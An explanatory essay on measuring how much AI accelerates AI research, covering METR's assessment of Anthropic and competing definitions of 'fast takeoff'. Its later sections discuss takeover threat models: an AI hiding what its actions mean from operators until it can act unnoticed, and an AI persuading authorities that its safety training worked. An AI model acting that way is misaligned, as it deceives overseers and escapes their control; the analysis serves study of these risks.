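| Share of research AI leads | The part of its research in which AI takes the lead and people supervise |
| Uplift of a person | How many times more a researcher gets done with AI than without it |
| Growth in research output | How many times more useful results the whole laboratory produces |
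| Progress multiplier | How many times faster AI improves than it would without AI's help in research |

Suppose a researcher still writes 100 lines of code a day, as she did before using AI, but AI now adds 900 lines of tests and charts that she would otherwise have skipped. AI then writes 90% of her code without saving her any time.

If AI instead writes code that she would have had to write herself, she saves time, but only on that part of her job. Suppose a project takes her ten days, five for coding and five for deciding what to try and making sense of the results. If AI makes the coding 10 times faster, the coding takes half a day and the whole project takes 5.5 days, so she works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, she would only work twice as fast.

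Her laboratory gains less than she does if it is short of computing power for experiments. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that labour accounts for a third of research effort and experiments for the rest. If all staff become 1.8 times as productive but the number of experiments stays the same, research output rises by about 22%. Progress also comes from larger training runs, which depend on buying chips. If these account for half of the improvement in AI, 22% more research makes AI improve only 11% faster. AI could therefore write nearly all of this laboratory's code, ten times as fast as people did, and the progress multiplier would still be only 1.11.

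The figures can also diverge in the other direction. An AI system that leads none of the research could still greatly increase what researchers learn from the same chips by warning them about experiments that are bound to fail.

### More code, and what comes of it

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who also worked on METR's time-horizon study, argues that we can learn a good deal about uplift from this eightfold rise. He finds that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher produces. He doesn't conclude that researchers get eight times as much done, because coding is only part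 of research.

Growth in code output can be used to estimate growth in research output, but the estimate depends on how far code can substitute for other work. If every finding needs code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers have no use for eight times as much code unless they also do eight times as much of everything else, so an eightfold rise in useful code implies an eightfold rise in research. If extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, the same rise in code implies a smaller gain in research. In one common model, where code accounts for a third of the value of research, eight times the code with the same amount of everything else doubles research output, because 2 is the cube root of 8.

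All this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI needs twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold rise counts as only fourfold, and the gain in the example falls from 2 to about 1.6. Kwa states this assumption and notes that others at METR disagree with him.

In a study of software in general, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). A rise in activity therefore can't be taken as an equal rise in output, though these numbers may not carry over to AI research. Downloads depend on how many people want another app, while an AI laboratory uses its own discoveries and can use as many as it makes.

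### Tasks that AI leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic described its R&D Automation Index, which grades research work by how large a part Claude plays in it. At one level Claude collaborates with people, and at a higher level, AL4, it "leads" the work under human supervision. Above AL4, Claude would do the work autonomously, which had not yet happened. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

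Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make these ratings. A model may overrate what another version of itself contributed. The index could also change if the company switches to a newer rater, even if people and AI work together just as before. Having researchers grade a sample of the same tasks would help check for both problems.

Even a perfectly rated index would not measure how fast research is going. If the 26% of tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now take none, the same people would get through their work 1.35 times as fast. The real saving on those tasks is smaller, because someone has to supervise Claude, but Claude also saves time on the tasks where it only helps. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will be leading the company's internal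 research by the middle of 2027. Even then, researchers could still have to wait for the same experiments to run on the same chips.

OpenAI uses a milestone instead of an index. Its goal was an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September 2026 it said it had reached this goal, based on its own measurements. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

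The definition is based on the size of the task people can hand over, much like a time horizon. It doesn't include how long the intern takes, how much computing it uses or how often someone has to intervene. A researcher who hands over a three-day task and spends two days repairing the result still has an automated intern by this definition, but saves only one day.

### Asking people, and testing them

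The easiest way to estimate how much uplift a person gets from AI is to ask them. The METR survey mentioned earlier asked 349 technical workers, though METR's *Featured Research* cautions that the gains they reported may be too large. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and it pointed to earlier research in which people answered similar questions unreliably.

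The answer depends a good deal on how the question is worded. A programmer who finishes each task twice as fast may spend the time she saves on tasks that are hardly worth doing. She could truthfully report a multiplier of 2 if asked about speed and 1.2 if asked about value.

To avoid relying on people's impressions, researchers can choose at random which tasks a developer may do with AI, then compare how long the two groups of tasks take. METR began its second such study in August 2025, with 10 developers from its first study and 47 new ones from a wider range of open-source projects. By February 2026, METR (2026) had reported that the results were hard to interpret because the developers and tasks that AI helps most may be missing from the experiment.

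Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI makes nine of them 1.2 times as fast and the tenth 10 times as fast, so all ten take 7.6 hours, an overall speedup of about 1.3 times. If she leaves the tenth task out of the experiment because she might have to do it without AI, the measured speedup is only 1.2 times. As AI becomes more useful, there are more tasks like this, and fewer developers will agree to work without it. METR is changing the design of its study for this reason.

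Records of what people did with AI are easier to collect. In a research note, METR used 5,305 transcripts of its own staff working with Claude Code, a programming agent, to try to find an upper limit on the gains. Transcripts are better suited to an upper limit than to an estimate, because people ask AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. If an agent takes ten minutes to do an analysis that would have taken a person five hours, it seems to have saved nearly five hours, but perhaps nobody would have done the analysis without it.

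### METR inside Anthropic

All of these methods start with measurements of code, tasks or people, and researchers then have to infer the pace of AI progress from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead starts with the progress and works back to its causes. METR published it on 5 November after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff.

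METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon stop it. It saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient training had become, figures on staff and computing power, counts of code, and internal surveys. It also held about 15 interviews, which by agreement excluded the most sensitive topics. Thezvi reports that METR submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public.

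The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall judgement is more cautious. Most of the staff on the project think that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but only on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and they are even less certain about work that is harder to specify.

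A figure like 1.9 is a ratio of two slopes. According to Hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic calculated such ratios for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, by picking a date or model as the breakpoint, fitting a straight line to the scores on each side, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one.

The ratio can depend heavily on the choice of breakpoint. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and the scores are 100, 105, 110 and 125. If the break comes at the third model, scores rose by 10 points a year before it and 30 points a year after it, a ratio of 3. If it comes at the second model, they rose by 10 points a year before it and 20 after it, a ratio of 2. For Mythos Preview, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 depending on the breakpoint.

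The scores are also uncertain. In Epoch AI's public index, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 134.3, with an interval from 129.9 to 138.7. That interval is about nine points wide, while the best models gain only about 14 points a year. Errors of this size matter less when the line is fitted to many models, but there aren't very many in a single year.

METR could include models in its estimate that the public had not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. In its technical documentation for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. These internal models don't fit the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and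 otherwise continued as before. One could argue for that view from the public models alone, thezvi writes.

### Reasons for the faster pace

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but is very uncertain about the number. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster pace began.

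New training methods could also explain faster progress. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had sped up since 2023, and that separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, brought a one-off jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. People could have invented this method without help from AI, and progress would still have accelerated. Epoch AI's data cover the whole industry over a longer period, so they don't contradict METR's 80%, but they show that a faster pace is not by itself evidence of feedback.

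Polls of Anthropic's staff seem to point to a much larger effect than METR found. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported about half that figure. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

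The twelvefold figure could be right even if the pace has only doubled. If labour is a third of research effort and the number of experiments is fixed, 12 times the labour raises research effort by a factor of 2.3, and six times the labour raises it by a factor of 1.8. So a person's reported uplift could double within months while the laboratory's output rose by about a quarter. METR says that the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace, and they can't show much more than that.

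METR's staff had reasons to expect a smaller effect. Advances tend to get harder to find, and progress had depended heavily on adding computing power, so other inputs would have had to grow remarkably for the pace to double. Thezvi adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's figure is somewhat more credible because METR had not expected it.

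METR says it could still be wrong in either direction. It may have overestimated the acceleration if it gave too little weight to causes other than AI, or to the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. METR may instead have underestimated the acceleration, because the index has sometimes grown less than the models' real-world effects and some growth rates may have risen again recently.

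Outsiders can't do much to settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions were important, but it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would help others go faster and increase the risks that METR is worried about.

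That is a real drawback of publishing, but it doesn't make the conclusions easier to verify. Thezvi thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the public evidence. It may be, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to fit it together.

### A doubling, or a doubling due to AI

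Whether AI has doubled the pace matters for Anthropic's own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives its two conditions in the version that took effect in July:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
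2. The acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It had become less confident that the speedup was below this threshold, because its most concrete tests were too easy for the newest models. METR reviewed both the public report and a private version and found, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In September, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. By early November, it was telling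 investors in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the twofold threshold.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment, did not see the unredacted report, and speaks only for herself.

The answer depends partly on what one does with METR's 80%. The following figures are arithmetic, not METR's results:

| Pace compared with the past | AI's part as 80% of the added speed | AI's part as 80% of the logarithm |
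|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (low end of the interval) | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 2.8 (high end) | 2.44 | 2.28 |

In the middle column, the pace has risen by 0.9, and AI accounts for 0.72 of that. In the last column, the causes are multiplied, with AI raising the pace 1.67-fold and everything else raising it 1.14-fold, for a combined factor of 1.9. On either calculation, AI's contribution is less than a doubling at the central estimate and well over a doubling at the high end.

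The progress multiplier can give a third answer, because it compares the actual pace with what the pace would have been without AI. If other causes alone would have added 0.18, the pace without AI would have been 1.18. The multiplier is then the actual pace, 1.9, divided by 1.18, or 1.61.

However, nobody has observed how fast Anthropic would now be progressing without AI, and that pace may differ from its old one. If ideas had become so much harder to find that the pace without AI would be 0.9 times the old one, the multiplier would be 2.1, even though the measured acceleration is only 1.9. METR's 80% instead implies that the other causes together would have sped progress up a little.

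As Cotra words it, though, the threshold requires overall progress to be twice as fast and AI to be a plausible explanation, but AI doesn't have to account for a doubling by itself. If that is the right reading, one should compare 2 with the full 1.9 or with METR's "around twice", not with 80% of either. The condition also covers what Anthropic expects, so a company that measures 1.9 and sees the pace still rising has met it.

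This makes Cotra's conclusion reasonable, but there are two objections to it. The condition is about overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. The condition also uses the *fastest* sustained past rate for comparison, and METR suspects that Anthropic's earlier rate was unusually low. If some earlier period was 1.2 times as fast as the average METR used, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. On 5 November McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

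### A higher speed and a rising speed

If a laboratory used to gain 14 points a year on a capability index and now gains 28, its pace has doubled. That matters even if the pace stays at 28 points a year, but an intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising.

The 1.9 figure cannot show this because it comes from fitting a straight line to each side of October 2025, which gives only one speed for each period. Over a year, a constant speed of 2 times the old pace, a steady rise from 1.5 to 2.5 times and a steady fall from 2.5 to 1.5 times would all produce the same total gain. The first would be a lasting improvement in tools, the second might be the beginning of an explosion, and the third would be a burst that is already fading.

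The published estimates of at least 1.5 in September, 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 in November don't show that the speed is rising, because they don't measure it at three different times. The step from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding newer models to the same comparison, so it reflects a better estimate as well as any change in the pace. Measuring a rise would require estimating the pace separately for successive periods, and a few months contain so few models that the uncertainty would be very large.

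Other measures of AI progress have a similar problem. In Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grows 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. This growth looks super-exponential because Anthropic, which has been growing 10-fold a year, is becoming a larger part of the total, while OpenAI has been growing 3- to 4-fold. If one company starts at $10 billion and triples every year while another starts at $1 billion and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays constant. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep up its rate once it accounts for most of the revenue.

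Some evidence nevertheless suggests that research at Anthropic could keep speeding up. METR thinks that AI's contribution to the acceleration has grown. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still use AI mainly as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It also found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

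Cotra's subtitle is "if acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Suppose that AI has doubled the pace of research. If the pace keeps doubling every year, the next three years bring 2, 4 and 8 years of progress at the old rate, or 14 in all, compared with 6 if the acceleration doesn't compound and the pace stays at 2. Even the faster path is not singular, because its doublings come at regular intervals instead of ever sooner. Which path Anthropic is on depends on whether the next doubling of the pace takes more improvement in AI than the last one did, and METR's comparison contains only one doubling.

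## What "fast takeoff" means: economic growth, milestones and power

People could agree that AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic and still disagree about whether a fast takeoff has begun, because they define the term differently. In 2020 the researcher Matthew Barnett complained that when he asked people arguing for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff to be specific, they described something quite different from what he had expected. His survey, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, collects about a dozen definitions. Some concern how quickly AI systems improve, and others concern how quickly the world changes as a result. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, call these the capabilities takeoff speed and the impact takeoff speed.

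The labels "fast" and "slow" sometimes have little to do with speed. Hanson thought AI might make the world economy double within months, yet Barnett lists his view as a "slow" takeoff because Hanson doubted that any one project would outstrip the rest of the world.

### The main definitions

Bostrom measures takeoff in calendar time, from when a system reaches roughly the human level to when its intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thought a slow takeoff would give governments time to react and let people test each more powerful system before building the next.

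Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, instead calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Barnett adds a third possibility, "no takeoff", in which output never grows that quickly, even if superintelligent machines exist. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with the world economy's usual 3 or 4%, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be the fastest growth in history.

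In his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. A task counts if AI could automate it, even if nobody uses AI to do it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures the time between named milestones:

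| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replaces an AI project's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Fully automates AI research, which makes human researchers obsolete |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Leads the project's best researcher by twice as much as that person leads the median researcher |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | At least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
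| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, estimates a 30% chance of getting from the automated coder to ASI within a year and a 60% chance within three years. With his settings, the model gives 26% and 43%. He raised the three-year figure more because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

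The date of ASI therefore depends on the choice of scale, as Chalmers's definition of superintelligence does. If the median professional scores 1 and the best human 4, the gap is 3 and ASI begins at 10. If we take base-2 logarithms first, the two people score 0 and 2, and ASI begins at 6, which is 64 on the original scale. If ability on the original scale doubles every year, ASI arrives about 2.7 years later when we use the logarithmic scale.

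Barnett also defines a "continuous" takeoff, in which AI develops roughly as one would expect from extrapolating past progress. This definition builds on work by the researcher Katja Grace, who measures a jump by how many years of ordinary progress it equals. If a score normally rises by 15 points a year, a new model that adds 60 points at once is a four-year jump.

### One history under five definitions

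In the following invented history, AI systems improve steadily, but companies and regulators are slow to let them do much. The figures are for the start of each year.

| Year | World output | Cognitive tasks AI could do | Best test score | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 200 | |
| 2 | 106 | 35% | 230 | |
| 4 | 113 | 55% | 260 | Automated coder |
| 6 | 122 | 80% | 290 | Roughly human-level AI |
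| 7 | 128 | 100% | 305 | |
| 8 | 140 | 100% | 320 | ASI, as AI Futures defines it |
| 9 | 300 | 100% | 335 | Superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it |

| Definition | What it measures here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 3 years, from year 6 to year 9 | Moderate |
| Christiano | Output rises 24% in the four years before it first doubles in one | Fast |
| Davidson | 7 years, from year 0 to year 7 | A length, with no set line between slow and fast |
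| AI Futures | 4 years, from year 4 to year 8 | Slower than Lifland thinks likely |
| Continuous takeoff | 15 points every year | Continuous |

The test scores would look normal for nine years, but growth in world output would jump from 9% in one year to 114% in the next.

Whether a takeoff counts as fast also depends on how time is measured. Barnett reports a proposal by Tobias Baumann to measure takeoff in "economic time", which runs faster when the economy grows faster. At 3% annual growth, output would take about 30 years to rise from 122 to 300, so Bostrom's three-year takeoff lasts about three decades in economic time and counts as slow.

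Now suppose that AI capabilities had been the same at every date, but regulators had been more permissive, and output had risen from 113 in year 4 to 240 in year 8 and 520 in year 9. Output would have doubled over four years before it doubled in one, so the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that this definition can classify a takeoff as fast even without such delays, because AI may have no major effect on the economy until it is nearly transformative. A reply to that post calculates when this happens. It assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and it fixes human output at 100. If AI output triples every year, it grows from about 1 to 100 in four years, which raises the total from 101 to 200. A year later, AI output is 300 and the total is 400. With a little growth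 in human output, the four-year doubling comes first, and the takeoff is slow. If AI output grows tenfold every year, the total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 12.5 to 125. In the four years before that, AI had added only about 12% to the total, so the takeoff is fast. The takeoff therefore counts as fast if AI output grows more than about threefold a year.

### Why the "slow" takeoff can come sooner

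Christiano wrote in 2018 that a slow takeoff seems to mean AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. He was comparing takeoffs that reach superintelligence at the same time. If that happens in year 20, AI might double the economy between years 12 and 16 in a slow takeoff, while in a fast one it is still a minor industry in year 16.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay line by line, and the two then argued about it in an online chat, published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Yudkowsky called this way of putting it disingenuous, because the date of superintelligence differs between the two views. Someone who expects a slow takeoff might predict huge economic effects in year 20 and superintelligence in year 25, while someone who expects a fast one might predict superintelligence in year 10 with hardly any economic effects before it. In that case the fast takeoff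 brings powerful AI sooner, measured from today.

Both comparisons are valid, but they hold different things fixed. Early usefulness could also cause superintelligence to arrive sooner. In Davidson's framework, better AI automates more tasks, which increases its economic impact and attracts more investment, which pays for even better AI.

The term "slow takeoff" made this hard to follow because it sounds like a claim that powerful AI is a long way off. One reader later recalled that people had conflated slow takeoff with long timelines because Christiano seemed to believe in both.

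### Whether world output is the right measure

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that what matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Some AI abilities would speed up the economy and some would bring about the point of no return, each after its own delay. Anyone who uses economic output to measure takeoff has to show that the two sets of abilities arrive together and that the delays are similar.

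Kokotajlo describes several ways in which they could come apart:

- New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day is no use for automating ordinary jobs, but it could be the power behind a political faction.
- Faster growth requires new products, factories and robots, which take years. A political or military takeover can be quicker.
- Rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it.
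- AI that is good at persuasion might damage public debate so badly that people can no longer solve the problems AI causes.

Kokotajlo thinks a dangerous AI wouldn't have to win a war and might only have to convince the authorities that its safety training had worked and that the people who want more safeguards are paranoid. In the invented history, this could happen in year 6, when output is growing by about 5% a year.

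Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth didn't accelerate much until around 1850. This shows that control over much of the world can shift before output accelerates. The precedent is weaker evidence about AI, because the conquests took centuries, and he warns against relying heavily on such analogies.

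Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slower the more it meets five conditions before the point of no return: small failures give people a warning, the important AI systems differ from one another, many people are worried about the risk, many projects share in the progress, and the world is already strange and changing fast. A takeoff can be slow by these conditions but fast by Christiano's test. For example, if companies need years to deploy new technology, everybody may be alarmed about AI and many projects may be competing long before AI affects economic output. The reverse could happen if a government requisitioned the country's computing centres and built a human-level AI that cost $10,000 per hour of thought. That AI might neutralise its opponents quickly but be too expensive to transform the economy, so output would still double over four years before it doubled in one.

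Output still has advantages as a measure. Statisticians already track it, people who disagree about intelligence can agree on the figures, and "twice as much output" has a clearer meaning than "twice as intelligent". Kokotajlo concedes that his definition has no precise criteria, and two people could watch the same events and disagree about how strange the world had become.

Christiano's case for watching the economy also depends on competition. He argues that if a system can take over the world within a day, then years earlier a weaker system could have done it in a month. Companies would have built the weaker systems because they would be enormously valuable. If AI could suddenly end the world, we should also see products worth $100 billion a year appear suddenly.

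This works best where buyers can use a new ability at once. Yudkowsky thinks they can't in most of the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes years. He therefore expects output to stay on trend until the world ends, and says his main scenario is 5% growth followed by human extinction within seconds. Christiano's test would classify that scenario as fast only if world output includes whatever the machines build afterwards.

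Large improvements in AI can also have little effect on output. Suppose people at first spend half their money on things AI can make, and always buy those things and everything else in the same proportion. If AI makes its share of the goods ten times cheaper, the same money buys 1.8 times as much of everything. If AI makes them 10,000 times cheaper, it buys twice as much, so the further thousandfold fall in cost raises output by only a tenth. Ordinary growth is therefore poor evidence that nothing dangerous is happening, even though fast growth would be strong evidence that AI had changed the world.

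### From ability to power

AI Impacts, a research group, describes takeoff as something like AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. That is probably what most people worry about, but it puts power into the definition. Consider this argument:

1. The capability of AI systems will soon far exceed humanity's.
2. A system whose capability far exceeds humanity's can take control of the world.
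3. So AI systems will soon be able to take control of the world.

If capability means performance on cognitive tasks, test scores can support premise 1, but premise 2 needs an argument about how such performance leads to control. If capability means the power to bring about whatever one wants, premise 2 is true by definition, but rising test scores no longer establish premise 1, because premise 1 already contains most of what the argument was supposed to prove.

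A system with great cognitive ability needs at least four other things before it can control events. One is resources. Kokotajlo's expensive AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, so with a million dollars it can think for only 100 hours unless it persuades someone to pay for more. Another is access to machines, money or people who will act for it. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that can drive perfectly but can't put a car on the road because it can't get past the bureaucracy.

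The system also needs secrecy if people would try to stop it. In an example from Yudkowsky and Christiano's exchange, an AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators has good reason to wait, since they would probably catch it. Once it can hide everything, it has reason to act, so a slight rise in ability takes its effect on the world from nothing to a great deal.

Finally, it needs a large enough lead over its rivals, which include other AI systems and people who use them. Christiano and Kokotajlo disagree about how large. Christiano expects somebody to have used a slightly weaker system first, so that no new system faces a defenceless world. Kokotajlo thinks a modest lead can be enough, because a conqueror can start small and grow. He points out that Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico, and that the European empires conquered others while they fought one another.

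Yudkowsky argues that smooth progress in technology doesn't guarantee smooth progress in ability, which in turn doesn't guarantee a smooth impact. He says that no cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions a year before Bitcoin, and that chimpanzees, with nearly the same kind of brain as ours, didn't get 10% of the way to the Moon. This is a good reason not to infer a gradual impact from gradual improvement in test scores. But thresholds can also hold impact back. For example, regulators keep the vaccines and cars in Yudkowsky's examples off the market, and his scenario requires an AI that can bypass those regulators altogether. That may be possible, but the AI being far more intelligent than we are doesn't by itself explain how.

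### The search for a bet

In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a prediction they disagreed on and could check within a few years. Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful until it doubled the overall speed of AI research, which would then double again after perhaps six months, and again after three more. When asked whether one could measure the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky objected, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested measuring the fall in the computing power needed for a fixed task, or the quality of results for a fixed budget. Yudkowsky thought the first would be cool to measure, but not obviously relevant to anything important.

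They then considered income as a measure. Christiano predicted that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's programming model, would start small and roughly double each year. Yudkowsky was willing to consider betting on "literally anything else but that", but he wouldn't have been surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. He added that competition could keep a company's income low even if its product became very valuable.

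A bet on whether world output would grow by 10% in a year looked more promising. Christiano thought such growth was very likely before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve, and said that if AI clearly caused it, events would fit Christiano's view much better than his own. But if it never happened, Yudkowsky could win the bet only when the world was ending.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually settled on a bet about mathematics. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, by 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that systems from OpenAI and Google had both scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Christiano explained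 on the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that people were unsure whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year. According to a reader's comment, the market resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so by Christiano's reckoning Yudkowsky earned one bit of credit. If no AI had won, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he thought the bet had little bearing on their main disagreement, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving and there was no trend to extrapolate. Both systems failed on the hardest problem, which he had given an AI a 4% chance of solving. Epoch AI's *We didn’t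 learn much from the IMO* adds that publicly available models could already solve some problems of medium difficulty, which left the new systems little room to show progress without solving the hardest one.

A four-year doubling of the world economy before the end of the world would have tested the dispute more directly. Yudkowsky said he thought it was much more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano offered to bet on a similar period of fast growth. Yudkowsky would win once the end looked too close for four more years of progress, though Christiano admitted that a bet that paid out only then was unsatisfying.
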